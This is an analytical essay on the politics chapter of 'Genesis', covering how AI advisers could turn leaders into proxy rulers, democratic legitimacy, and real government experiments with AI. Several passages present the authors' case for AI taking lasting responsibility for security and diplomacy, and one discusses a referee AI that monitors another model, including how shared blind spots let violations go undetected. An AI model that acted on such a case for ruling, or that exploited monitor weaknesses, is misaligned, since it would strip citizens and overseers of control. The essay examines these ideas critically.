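# AI in Politics and Leadership in "Genesis" by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt

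## The book, its authors and the chapter on politics

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024) is a book by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt about how people should live alongside machines more intelligent than they are. Little, Brown and Company published it on November 19, 2024, almost a year after Kissinger died. In "Politics," one of its eight chapters, the authors consider what happens when rulers take advice from artificial intelligence, and what happens if the advice becomes so good that people let the machine rule.

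### The authors and how they finished the book

Kissinger was the diplomat of the three. Born in Germany in 1923, he served in the U.S. Army in the Second World War, taught history and government at Harvard for two decades, and became National Security Advisor and Secretary of State under Presidents Nixon and Ford, according to the biography on Hachette Book Group's page for *Genesis*. The Associated Press reporter Nancy Benac (2023), in *Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Nixon and Ford, dies at 100*, wrote of his "behind-the-scenes manipulation of power." He had therefore done the job that he and his co-authors imagine a machine doing. His interest in AI came late in life. Daniel Smith, in his review *Genesis*, traces it to 2016, when Schmidt persuaded him to attend a lecture on AI at the Bilderberg meeting, a private annual conference of politicians and business leaders.

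Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and served as its chief executive and later its executive chairman. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's position in AI. He also published an earlier book on AI that year with Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT.

Mundie joined Microsoft in 1992 and retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer. He sat on technology advisory bodies under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. He still had ties to the AI industry when the book came out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, billed him as an adviser to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at its *Book Launch* (2024). Mundie told Marketplace in *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025) that he had begun working with OpenAI's Sam Altman about six years earlier, mostly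 on long-term policy.

A fourth name, Eleanor Runde, appears on the title page after the word "with." Publishers usually reserve that word for someone who helped write a book, but Smith lists Runde as its editor.

Kissinger died on November 29, 2023, at the age of 100. Accounts differ slightly on how much of the book he had finished. Schmidt discussed the writing at the Nixon Library in March 2025, at the event on which the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) is based. Ralph Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, citing the recording, reports that Schmidt called Kissinger the leader in the writing and editing, and said Kissinger finished the last chapter the week before he died. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Mundie and Schmidt finished the combined work after his death, as he had asked before he died.

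Both can be true if Kissinger left a complete draft that the other two then revised. They had time to do so, since the historian Niall Ferguson dated his foreword July 2024. In a tribute at the front of the book, Mundie and Schmidt write that they wanted to preserve the originality of Kissinger's thinking and the tone of his voice. That generous aim makes it much harder to work out who wrote what.

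### Where "Politics" stands and what it is about

The book has three parts. The first covers discovery, the brain and reality. The second, "The Four Branches," covers four fields that the authors expect AI to change: politics, security, prosperity and science. "Politics" is chapter 4, which starts on page 81 and runs for 28 pages. The third part is a single chapter on strategy, and a short conclusion follows. The anonymous reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024) noticed how much attention the authors give to AI in government and guessed that this was "a nod to Kissinger."

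In the chapter, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt consider what a society should do with a machine whose judgment is better than that of its rulers. They open with the Aztecs' reception of the Spanish conquistadors. The book also discusses Plato's ideal ruler, the philosopher-king, who governs by right of superior wisdom and not by consent. In Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), an NPR interview, Schmidt discussed what would follow if a machine became that king. The Kirkus reviewer pointed out that even if a machine always makes the correct choice, citizens and their leaders may still object to surrendering their free will to it, while autocrats may take an interest. Marketplace's interviewer asked Mundie whether governments should cede decisions to an AI whose insights no human could provide. He replied that the breadth of such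 machines was "one of the central features of the book," and that it was both good and bad news, because the machines could solve problems that people cannot, and "we won't understand it all."

### Whose views are they?

In his foreword to *Genesis*, Ferguson, who is Kissinger's biographer, credits the book's optimism to Mundie and Schmidt. He sees it in the passages about *Homo technicus*, a human being who lives in symbiosis with machines, and about a new standard of wealth and well-being. He recognizes Kissinger in the recurring warnings, such as those that humanity's survival is at stake or that an AI without proper controls could gather knowledge for destructive ends.

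Ferguson's division between Kissinger and the two technologists surely has some merit. Christopher Salvi (2024), in *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence*, also calls Mundie an optimist, and reports that Mundie credited Kissinger with helping him see AI as a human problem as well as a technical one. But Ferguson argues from resemblance, since the warnings sound to him like an essay that Kissinger published in 2018. He also attributes the sentence about wealth and well-being to the two technologists, while the English edition, as Losey quotes it, presents it as the belief of the book's authors, which on its face includes Kissinger.

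Ferguson finds Kissinger's unmistakable hand in a grim passage near the end of the book, about crises arriving at a pace that overwhelms people, with no certainty that they will survive. Losey connects the ending with Kissinger's last days, but he picks the hopeful final paragraphs, where the authors look at what some call humanity's final act and "perceive instead a new beginning." Both readers are sympathetic, yet they find Kissinger in passages with opposite moods, so style alone is a poor guide to who wrote the ending.

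Mundie and Schmidt also gave warnings about AI when they promoted the book. On publication day, Axios' *Henry Kissinger AI book released* (2024) included a warning from each author. Kissinger warned that humanity is "trying to wield a power it cannot possibly understand," Mundie that humans will no longer be at the top of the scale of intelligence, and Schmidt that humanity could become "the dog" to AI's human. The reviewer in The Spectator's *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025) thought that the authors as a group "don't seem optimistic."

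Readers of "Politics" can tell that all three men were willing to sign each sentence, but not who proposed it, who softened it or who let it through without much caring. So a line from the chapter can't be attributed to Mundie alone, as his answer to an interviewer can.

Interviews sometimes show which author holds a view expressed in the book. In the chapter on security, the authors write that they believe "some of the risks of AI can be managed successfully only by AI itself." Mundie told Marketplace that he and a couple of others had reached much the same conclusion in conversations with people at OpenAI. He then spent about four years on a broad scheme of control, and he said that the high-level ideas in the book derive from a lot of that work. It is therefore fair to call this Mundie's view. Schmidt told NPR in 2025 that after thinking through the case of the machine king he prefers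 democracy, but his statement is not evidence of what Kissinger thought.

### Reviews, and how the text has aged

Reviewers disagreed about the book. The Kirkus reviewer's verdict was "Astute if often oddball insights." Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024) was harsher, calling the book "warmed-over" and criticizing the authors for speculating with very little evidence. The Spectator's review was kinder, but its author, the former diplomat Mitchell Reiss, had known Kissinger personally, according to Lake Placid News' *World View* (2025). The publisher's page includes praise from Altman and from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and Mundie has advised both men's companies. Smith reviewed the book favorably but suspects that the authors' optimism "may be colored by their interests."

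In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey called the book "frustratingly abstract and vague." He could not tell whether its authors consider human extinction worse than the loss of democracy. He thought their account of current AI was even weaker. They predict, for example, that machine intelligence may feel "eerily similar to the intelligence of the animals" in some phases of its development, but McCluskey wrote that this was plausibly true of the best systems for a short time around 2021 or 2022. He partly blamed the long delay between writing and publication.

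The Publishers Weekly reviewer had complained of nearly the opposite, that the authors pass too quickly over AI's limitations. McCluskey's objection has held up better. In December 2024, Schmidt said in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024) that the leading models were already at graduate level in math and physics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that it had reached its goal of "an automated research intern" and that its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labor. A machine whose advice is hard to beat is easier to imagine now than when Kissinger was writing. However, skill at research is different from skill at government, and neither gives anyone a right to rule.

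### Legitimacy, opacity and the adviser arrangement

A government has legitimacy when people accept its right to be obeyed. Legitimacy differs from power, since an occupying army can force people to obey without having any legitimacy. It also differs from competence. The candidate who loses an election may understand the economy better than the winner, but nobody has to obey the loser for that reason. Kissinger had worked with the idea since his doctoral thesis at Harvard, which had the word "legitimacy" in its title. The idea matters for the chapter because a machine could be very competent and have no legitimacy.

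Opacity is the difficulty of tracing why an AI system gave a particular answer. Engineers train a modern system on examples rather than writing out its rules, and training adjusts a huge number of internal values until the answers improve. Nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from those values. A user can ask the system to explain itself, but the explanation is another output and may not match the process that produced the answer. McCluskey quotes the authors wondering whether several AIs linked together would be more opaque than one working alone. Their larger fear is "a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority," a phrase quoted in the Publishers Weekly review.

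Rulers have always relied on experts whose reasoning they could not follow. Mundie draws on that comparison when he says that people will have to trust AI as much as they come to trust other humans. But a president who doubts a general can question him, ask another general, or look at his record in the last war. One of the harder problems in the subject is how far these checks would work on a machine whose reasoning nobody can trace.

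The cautious way to use such a machine is as an adviser. The AI analyzes and recommends, and a human leader decides and answers for the decision. Schmidt gave an example in the PBS interview when Walter Isaacson asked him about war. The American rule requires meaningful human control over weapons, and Schmidt expected that in practice "the computer will produce the battle plan and the human will authorize it." In his account, the human's approval provides legitimacy and someone to hold liable if the plan goes wrong. He added that Russia and China have no such doctrine.

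As early as 1968, Kissinger wanted computers to help officials make decisions. Ferguson describes a paper Kissinger wrote that January for the politician Nelson Rockefeller, arguing that senior officials had more information than they could cope with in a crisis. He wanted them to have regular briefings on likely trouble spots, with practical options and the probable consequences of each at home and abroad. After his first year in the Nixon White House, he tried to get his own computer for this purpose, but the CIA turned him down. That computer would have stored, sorted and displayed information, whereas the one in Schmidt's example writes the plan and the officer only approves or rejects it.

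## How AI could move from advising leaders to governing

An officer who can only approve or reject a machine's plan has already given up most of the work of planning. Something similar could happen to a president or a cabinet without anyone seizing power:

1. Leaders can absorb only a small fraction of the information that bears on their decisions.
2. An AI system can absorb far more of it.
3. The machine's advice becomes better than the leaders' own judgment.
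4. Leaders find it hard to justify overruling the advice.
5. The leader becomes a proxy ruler, who keeps the office while the machine makes the decisions.

The first three steps appear in survival8's *Politics (Ch.4)* (2026), an anonymous blogger's summary of the chapter. The blogger cites Deng Xiaoping, Alexander Hamilton and Lee Kuan Yew as brilliant leaders who still worked with a tiny part of the relevant information, and suggests that AI could become the most capable political adviser ever built. Schmidt himself made a similar prediction in the NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, saying that AI "should ultimately be able to follow reasoning better than humans."

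The last two steps are inferences. They fit the chapter's opening story, in which Cortés captured Montezuma and ruled the Aztecs through him, but survival8 doesn't describe the same thing happening to a modern president.

A president could come to defer to an AI adviser without being lazy or in awe of it. Suppose the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, so that exactly one of them is right, and the machine has been right in nine out of ten such disagreements. Unless the president has a particular reason to think this is the tenth case, overruling the machine will probably be a mistake. Such a reason is hard to find because the president can't search the machine's reasoning for errors. Political incentives also favor deference. After a disaster, a president who followed the machine's advice can say that anyone would have done so, while one who ignored it has no such excuse.

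But a score of nine out of ten requires a way to judge each result. In chess, everyone can see who won, but a government that raises taxes or sends troops abroad never finds out what would have happened otherwise, and people who agree about the results may still disagree about whether they were good. The third step is therefore much harder to establish than it looks. A machine could earn an excellent record on questions whose answers can be checked, such as next quarter's inflation, and a leader could then trust it equally on questions whose answers can't. That seems a likelier route to a proxy ruler than a machine that really is better at everything.

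### Plato's ruler and Aristotle's objections

The case for giving power to whoever knows best is much older than computers. In the *Republic*, Plato treats ruling as a skill, like medicine or navigation. He imagines a ship whose owner is strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people, the sailors for politicians, and the navigator for the philosopher. Plato would train a few gifted people for decades, deny them private property, and make them rule. They would rather study, and he thinks this reluctance is a good reason to trust them.

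According to a NetGalley reviewer who read an advance copy, *Genesis* treats a philosopher-king as a statistical impossibility, since one person would have to excel at both leadership and philosophy. A machine looks like a better candidate because it has no property to protect or relatives to promote, and its makers can give it more training than a human could complete in a lifetime.

According to survival8, Aristotle rejected Plato's ideal because no single human could know enough to rule alone. Aristotle does make this argument in the *Politics*, where he compares a crowd of ordinary people to a feast to which many guests bring dishes, which can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. Each citizen contributes some good sense, and together they may judge better than the best individual. If one machine could take in what all of them know, this argument would no longer count against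 rule by one.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the argument its modern form when he attacked central planning. He argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who know which machine stands idle or which customer is in a hurry, and that a planner can't collect it. According to SoBrief's unsigned summary, *Genesis* draws on Hayek, and AI could weaken his objection by processing far more information. It surely could, up to a point, but some of the knowledge Hayek had in mind doesn't exist until people have to choose. A baker may not know how much flour she would give up at a higher price until the price rises, and until then AI can't collect that information, however much computing power it has.

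Aristotle also had reasons for shared rule that have little to do with how much a ruler knows:

- The person who lives in a house is a better judge of it than the builder, and the diner is a better judge of a meal than the cook. Citizens live under the laws, so their verdict counts even when they couldn't have written them.
- A state that shuts most of its people out of office fills itself with enemies.
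- Where citizens are equals, justice requires them to take turns at ruling and being ruled.
- A large body of people is harder to corrupt than a single ruler, as a large quantity of water is harder to foul than a small one.

None of these gets weaker as the machine gets smarter, and the last may get stronger, because anyone who gained control of a single ruling machine would control all its decisions.

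Aristotle made one concession that defenders of machine rule could quote against him. He wrote that if someone's virtue and political ability exceeded those of everyone else combined, that person would be like a god among men, and the rest should obey gladly. But he required outstanding virtue as well as ability, and a record of good forecasts is evidence only of ability.

### The adviser and the limits of reason

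The obvious compromise is for AI to serve as philosopher to a human king. survival8 describes a hybrid in which AI advises elected leaders. The NetGalley reader also found this arrangement in the book, as a gray eminence who supplies the philosophy from behind the throne.

Behind-the-scenes advisers have often been more powerful than the people they advised. In his review of *Genesis*, Smith quotes a passage that draws on the political philosopher Leo Strauss, without naming its source: "The philosopher would rule the state through proximity to power." The word "rule" is important because it describes an adviser as governing. In the passage, the philosopher avoids the dirt of politics and society benefits from the advice, but it leaves open who is accountable for bad advice. The New York Journal of Books review of *Genesis* uses the phrase "philosophical co-ruler," which implies a larger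 role than adviser.

The chapter also raises doubts about whether good reasoning is enough to govern. In survival8's account, loyalty, pride, compassion and fear may stand in the way of the best policy, but they also hold a society together, and citizens might reject a government that lacks them even if its decisions were demonstrably better. A machine's advice is stronger in logic than in the other two means of persuasion the blogger takes from Aristotle, the speaker's credibility and appeals to emotion.

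The doubt is reasonable but easy to overstate. Millions of people accept interest rates set by central bankers they couldn't name, using models they have never seen, and few feel much loyalty to a central bank. They accept the rates partly because an elected parliament set up the bank, gave it its goals and can change its instructions. So people can accept decisions from experts they feel no loyalty to when an authority they recognize has chosen the experts' goals.

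survival8 raises the hardest kind of case, a policy that is best for humanity in the long run but harms people who are alive today. Some made-up numbers, which do not come from the book, show where the difficulty lies. Suppose a policy costs people now 1 unit of well-being and yields 3 units in 50 years. Economists compare such amounts by discounting, which shrinks a future gain by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. At a yearly rate *r*, the gain is worth 3/(1 + *r*)^50 today. At a rate of 1%, that comes to about 1.8, which is more than the cost, so the machine recommends the policy. At 3% it comes to about 0.7, and the machine recommends against it. The answer flips at roughly 2.2%.

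Better data would partly help in choosing a discount rate. If people in 50 years will be much richer than people today, extra wealth will matter less to them, and a machine might forecast their wealth quite well. But no forecast can show how much people alive now owe to those not yet born. Two citizens could accept all the machine's predictions and still disagree on whether the rate should be 1% or 3%.

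If the machine's report gives both results and the rate at which the answer flips, the leader can make the decision and defend it in public. If the report contains only the word "adopt," whoever set the rate has made the decision, and the leader may not notice that there was one. Kissinger's 1968 proposal for briefings with several practical options was closer to the first kind of report. After many reports of the second kind, a leader could become a proxy ruler without ever having been argued out of a decision.

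### How far the authors go in war and diplomacy

In their chapter on security, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt go well beyond using AI as an adviser. In the passages Losey quotes, they expect several superior AIs instead of one supreme machine, and suggest that these systems, "acting as countervailing forces," could be better equipped than humans to keep an equilibrium among states. "Non-human intelligence could thus manage its own emergence," they write, at least in national security and geopolitics. They admit that it is risky for AI to take early and lasting responsibility for the societies that made it, but they think the traditional approach, which depends on humans performing perfectly, may be riskier.

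In "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence," a *Foreign Affairs* essay published in the same month as the book in 2024, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt sound less comfortable with independent machines than they do in the book. They expect countries to have some stability as long as the major actors are human, even with AI "to inform, consult, and advise them." If AI becomes a practically independent political, diplomatic and military actor, they expect the old balance of power to give way to "a new, uncharted disequilibrium."

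It is hard to hold both views without weakening one of them. The authors could reply that the machines in the book balance one another while those in the essay do not, or that the machines would keep the peace only after a dangerous transition. But if machines balance one another, humans still have no part in keeping that balance. The authors seem aware of this, because they write in the essay that people may find it hard to admit that they have "come to cede too much power to machines."

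They argue for letting AI into diplomacy largely because of its impartiality. Both the book and the essay argue that people may accept "a mechanical third party" more readily in matters of security than elsewhere, just as a couple in a bitter divorce can see that they need a mediator. People know their rivals are self-interested, so they may prefer an impartial machine.

A divorce mediator, though, doesn't decide anything. Both spouses have to agree to the mediator, either can walk out, and the settlement binds them only if they sign it. The comparison supports a machine that proposes terms, but not one that imposes them. Yet one of the essay's examples needs a machine that can impose terms. The authors imagine machines that avoid war by making immediate, "carefully divided transfers of territory based on complex calculations," to which the people living there might object.

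A machine can also favor one side without having any self-interest. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 400 expert-written scenarios about crises, interventions, alliances and cooperation. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others. All of them showed some bias between countries, and they often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have different or smaller biases, but the result shows that machines are not automatically impartial. Governments would have to test for impartiality, and two hostile governments would have to agree on the test.

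Losey also repeats Schmidt's story that Kissinger liked to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and found that AI systems played it as well as he did. That is impressive given Kissinger's experience as a diplomat. But players win Diplomacy by taking territory from each other, so the skills it requires differ somewhat from those people look for in a mediator.

### What governments have done so far

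Albania has gone furthest, though only in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot on the government's online services portal, as the world's first AI minister, and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible." According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Diella does not appear in the presidential decree that appointed the cabinet, and Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Article 2 of the decree makes Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister," so he still makes the decisions and is accountable for them.

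Montezuma was a proxy ruler who kept his title while Cortés held the power. Diella reverses the roles, since the AI has the title and a human holds the power. Even an empty title can be useful to a politician. Artan Fuga, a communications professor and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that Rama had used the avatar to distract the opposition, which ended up debating Diella instead of the government's program.

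In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella, Albania's AI minister, had a real part in any decision. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described Diella's work on tenders as a future task. It also reported that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization, although the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. More recently, in a speech the Albanian government published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on the new procurement system was ready to begin. He wants Diella to oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the government's introduction to the speech, the technology will support every stage, but people will still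 make the decisions.

If the system works as Rama describes, the evaluation of bids deserves the most attention. When an official approves the machine's ranking of ten companies, the decision is legally a human one. Whether officials actually make the decision depends on how often they change the ranking and what happens to them when they do.

In August 2025 Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion. Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Min (2025) reported a backlash to his remarks. Legally, nothing had changed, because Swedish ministers still made the government's decisions collectively. His questions were also healthier than the critics allowed, since a leader who asks for the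 opposite view is using AI to consider more options. But he was consulting a private company's product about how to run the country, and voters learned of it only because he mentioned it in an interview.

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The government had already announced plans to use AI to draft and revise laws. An advisory member has no vote, so the human ministers still decide. This arrangement is supposed to work because a human answers for the decision, but the country's rulers do not have to answer to voters.

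All three governments leave the legal decision with humans. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar commitment on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when they agreed, as The Spectator's reviewer noted, that there must always be a human in the chain of command. Schmidt wanted a broader rule. At a Harvard event that month, he and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the United States and China could agree to keep decisions on deploying weapons in general under human control, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024).

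Neither rule specifies how long the human has to decide or how much of the machine's reasoning they can check. An officer who authorizes a computer-generated battle plan, as in Schmidt's example, would satisfy the broader rule.

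## Democratic consent and who writes the machine's rules

Requiring a human to approve every decision settles who is legally responsible for it, but not why anyone should obey. The philosopher David Estlund asks anyone who claims power on grounds of expertise, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even an AI system that made better decisions than any cabinet, on hard questions as well as easy ones, would still lack legitimacy.

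Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that rulers need good ends, but must also follow proper procedures and have the right to hold power, whereas some philosophers think governing well is enough. He allows that a good enough end could justify authoritarian means, provided that nobody could reach a comparable end in a less objectionable way. Machine rule will rarely meet that condition, because an elected government can take the machine's advice and get most of the benefit while keeping elections. The case for machine rule therefore has to rest on the good advice that elected leaders would ignore.

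### Three things citizens can demand

Citizens can demand a say in who rules them, reasons they can assess, and a way to remove rulers who fail.

Lazar likens voters' say to consent, which makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong. Both count for little when people don't know what they are agreeing to. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. A constable who orders a resident to pick up litter can't show that anyone gave him that power, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give it to him.

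Under the adviser arrangement, voters choose the leader but may not know how much of the job the leader has handed to a machine. A candidate could fix that by announcing which system she would use and for what. A country could also consent to machine rule in a referendum. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so voters would soon be ruled by a model they had never chosen. To renew their consent, they would need regular votes run by someone other than the machine.

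John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both, even when the results are good. He illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is room on a shelf. Unrelated products end up side by side, and workers need the software's directions to find anything. The system is more efficient than the old one, but nobody can follow how it works, even though everyone understands its purpose. Danaher fears that government could gradually become just as hard to understand as it adopts more of these convenient systems.

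Lazar thinks taxpayers should be able to examine the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just be told that it does so. He asks that a reasonably competent citizen be able to work out whether officials have the right to use the system and are using it properly, but he doesn't ask for an explanation of each decision. That seems more workable than requiring one, since no citizen has time to study every tax audit.

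An elected leader can often justify an AI's recommendation by giving reasons of her own. If an AI recommends a fuel tax and the finance minister sets out the case for it in parliament, voters can judge her case without knowing how the AI arrived at the recommendation, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. This stops working when the minister's only reason is that the AI is usually right. Under machine rule, there may be no minister to make the case.

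Mikhail Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because opaque rulers go on to violate obligations they owe the public. Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. He may be right, but the people who install the algorithms do have obligations, and they also create some of the opacity. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes the complexity of a model from the secrecy of companies that withhold its data and prompts. Complexity may be unavoidable, but a government can refuse to buy secret systems.

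Expert reviewers could check a machine on the public's behalf. Danaher is doubtful, because the reviewers may not be able to interpret the system. If they can, everyone else has to trust what they say, and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. But citizens already depend on auditors and judges whose work they couldn't do themselves, and most people accept this when rival experts see the same evidence and disagree in public.

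Voters have the most power to remove their rulers when the machine is only an adviser. They can dismiss a leader who follows bad advice, although her successor may consult the same machine. If the machine itself rules but voters can switch it off or change its goals, they are still in charge, and it is closer to a central bank than to a philosopher-king. If they can't, they have no remedy when it goes wrong. Even a legal right to switch it off could become worthless, because after twenty years few people would remember how to run a ministry and the country would stop functioning without the machine.

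### Schmidt's constitution

In the NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, Schmidt imagined giving an AI system a constitution, a written set of principles for it to follow, and asked who would get to write it. Agreement on the author would not remove his other worry. Human societies compromise, tolerate deviance and forgive some mistakes but not others, and Schmidt said people "would revolt" if a perfect computer told them what to do.

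Speed limits show what he means. Most drivers break them now and then, and the police ignore most violations. A machine that fined every driver for every extra mile an hour would apply the law exactly as written, and drivers would hate it. The constitution could tell the machine to be lenient, but whoever writes those rules would have to decide how lenient, and with whom.

Surveys give mixed support to Schmidt's prediction of a revolt. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021) found that 51% of Europeans favored giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. In the same survey, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favor and 60% of Americans were against. Respondents who said yes committed themselves to nothing, though, and some were probably just fed up with their parliaments.

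Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested how 572 people judged decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, and by the two together. Respondents tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, but lower for the chance it gave citizens to take part. These findings offer some support for using AI as an adviser and count against letting it rule.

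Both studies came out before ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since. AI companies and the government in Washington are the two most obvious answers to Schmidt's question about who writes the constitution. In more recent polling cited by Kevin Frazier, the host of a Lawfare podcast, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and only 17% trusted the government in Washington.

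For now, AI companies write the rules for their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution for them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The experiment was worthwhile, but the company could ignore the outcome, and people in other countries had no vote.

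In a passage of *Genesis* that The Washington Times quoted, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt write that "No single culture should expect to dictate to another" the morality of the machines that the other relies on. Machines would have to learn different rules for each country and ideally for each user, "within baseline constraints."

This approach is probably tolerant when applied to funeral rites or table manners. But a country is not the same as a culture, and a government that jails its critics could claim that its culture disapproves of criticism. The country's machines would then learn to treat criticism as wrong. Somebody also has to write the baseline constraints, which matter most because they apply to everyone.

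### Mundie's referee

Mundie told the podcast host Lynn Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, that AI is the first human invention "that doesn't stop at being a tool," and that people will find they have created a new species. He thinks society, rather than each developer, has to set the requirements for how AI systems behave. For that he wants a trust architecture, a shared system by which people and states could rely on AI and on each other's use of it. Otherwise, he fears, countries will ban whatever they distrust, which he told Starling Insights puts them on a path to isolation.

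The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, set out the plan in 2025 after a year of discussing it with Mundie. Its central part is a "trust adjudicator," a kind of referee inside every AI-enabled system:

1. A person or an AI tries to do something through the system.
2. The referee checks the action against the country's written laws.
3. Where no law applies, it falls back on widely shared principles such as honesty and fairness, which Mundie calls by the Greek word *doxa*.
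4. It lets the action go ahead or blocks it.

A talk quoted in *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance* describes the mechanism as a wrapper around an existing AI. The wrapper receives the AI's inputs and attempted outputs, and signs the outputs it permits. Each country would feed its rules into "a giant curated wiki." Mundie and colleagues have also trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it some basic moral reasoning. He told Friedman that this small experiment showed promise. By January 2026 the work had become part of a research initiative at Stanford, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026).

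The referee closely resembles the perfect computer in Schmidt's thought experiment. It would check every action, including actions by humans, against the law as written before the action happened. Friedman's examples are crimes that every country punishes, such as theft and murder. But he promises that neither China nor America would have to adopt the other's laws, so the referee would presumably block insults to the president in a country that forbids them.

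Mundie wants AI to help design the rules as well as enforce them. He told Thoman that reconciling different societies' rules is a "complex, high-dimensional problem," the kind that AI excels at and humans do not. This looks circular, since people who can't trust AI until there are rules for it would have to trust an AI to help design those rules. Mundie conceded to Marketplace that using an AI to govern other AIs "leads you to a whole other set of questions."

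Using one AI as a referee to check another's actions against human-written rules isn't circular. Accountants audit other accountants, and people can test the referee on cases where they already know the answer. The danger is that the referee and the model share weaknesses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 actions and the referee misses 1 violation in 100. If their failures are unrelated, 0.001 × 0.01 gives one undetected violation in 100,000 actions. If the referee can't detect the kinds of violation this model commits, the rate of undetected violations is one in 1,000.

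Deciding whose rules should win is a separate problem. An AI could list the disagreements between two societies and draft compromises, perhaps better than any diplomat. But to call a compromise fair, it needs a standard of fairness, and the societies may disagree about that too. If the AI supplies the standard, the argument does become circular. Mundie can avoid this by letting humans accept or reject the drafts. That is consistent with what he told Thoman, since he called AI "a better tool for humans" in this work just after arguing that it was more than a tool. But this makes the AI an adviser again, and the people who vote on the drafts will need reasons and the power to refuse.

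### Industry first, then a treaty

Mundie would let companies begin writing the rules before regulators do. In *Co-Evolution with AI*, an interview subtitled "Industry First, Regulators Later," he and Daniel Faggella explore how governance could grow out of commercial pressure and cooperation between firms in different countries. He told *Worth*, "It's hard to think through regulations before you've built anything," and praised OpenAI for releasing its systems early to learn from their use.

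Governments would then make a treaty-like agreement. Speaking to Marketplace, Mundie compared it to the controls on nuclear weapons, which came after the weapons. In Friedman's account, American and Chinese working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy, and countries that refused to comply could not trade or connect with the trusted systems.

There is a good practical case for this order, because legislators who have never seen a technology working tend to regulate it badly. But it puts consent last. By the time a parliament votes, companies will have built the referee and other firms will depend on it, so redesigning it would be expensive. A treaty also gives the decision to governments, some of which don't answer to their own people. Mundie seems fairly relaxed about such choices. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, he told Friedman, in *Anthropic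 has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, that such models should go only to "the most responsible governments and companies." He didn't propose anyone to judge which those are.

The US government and Anthropic are already in court over control of a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law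 was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

A state can't safely rely on a model if its maker can change how it behaves, but a company that forbids mass surveillance may be protecting citizens from their own government. Voters chose neither Anthropic's limits nor the Pentagon's refusal to accept them. A law on military uses of AI would have a better claim to legitimacy than either, because voters can remove the legislators who pass it.

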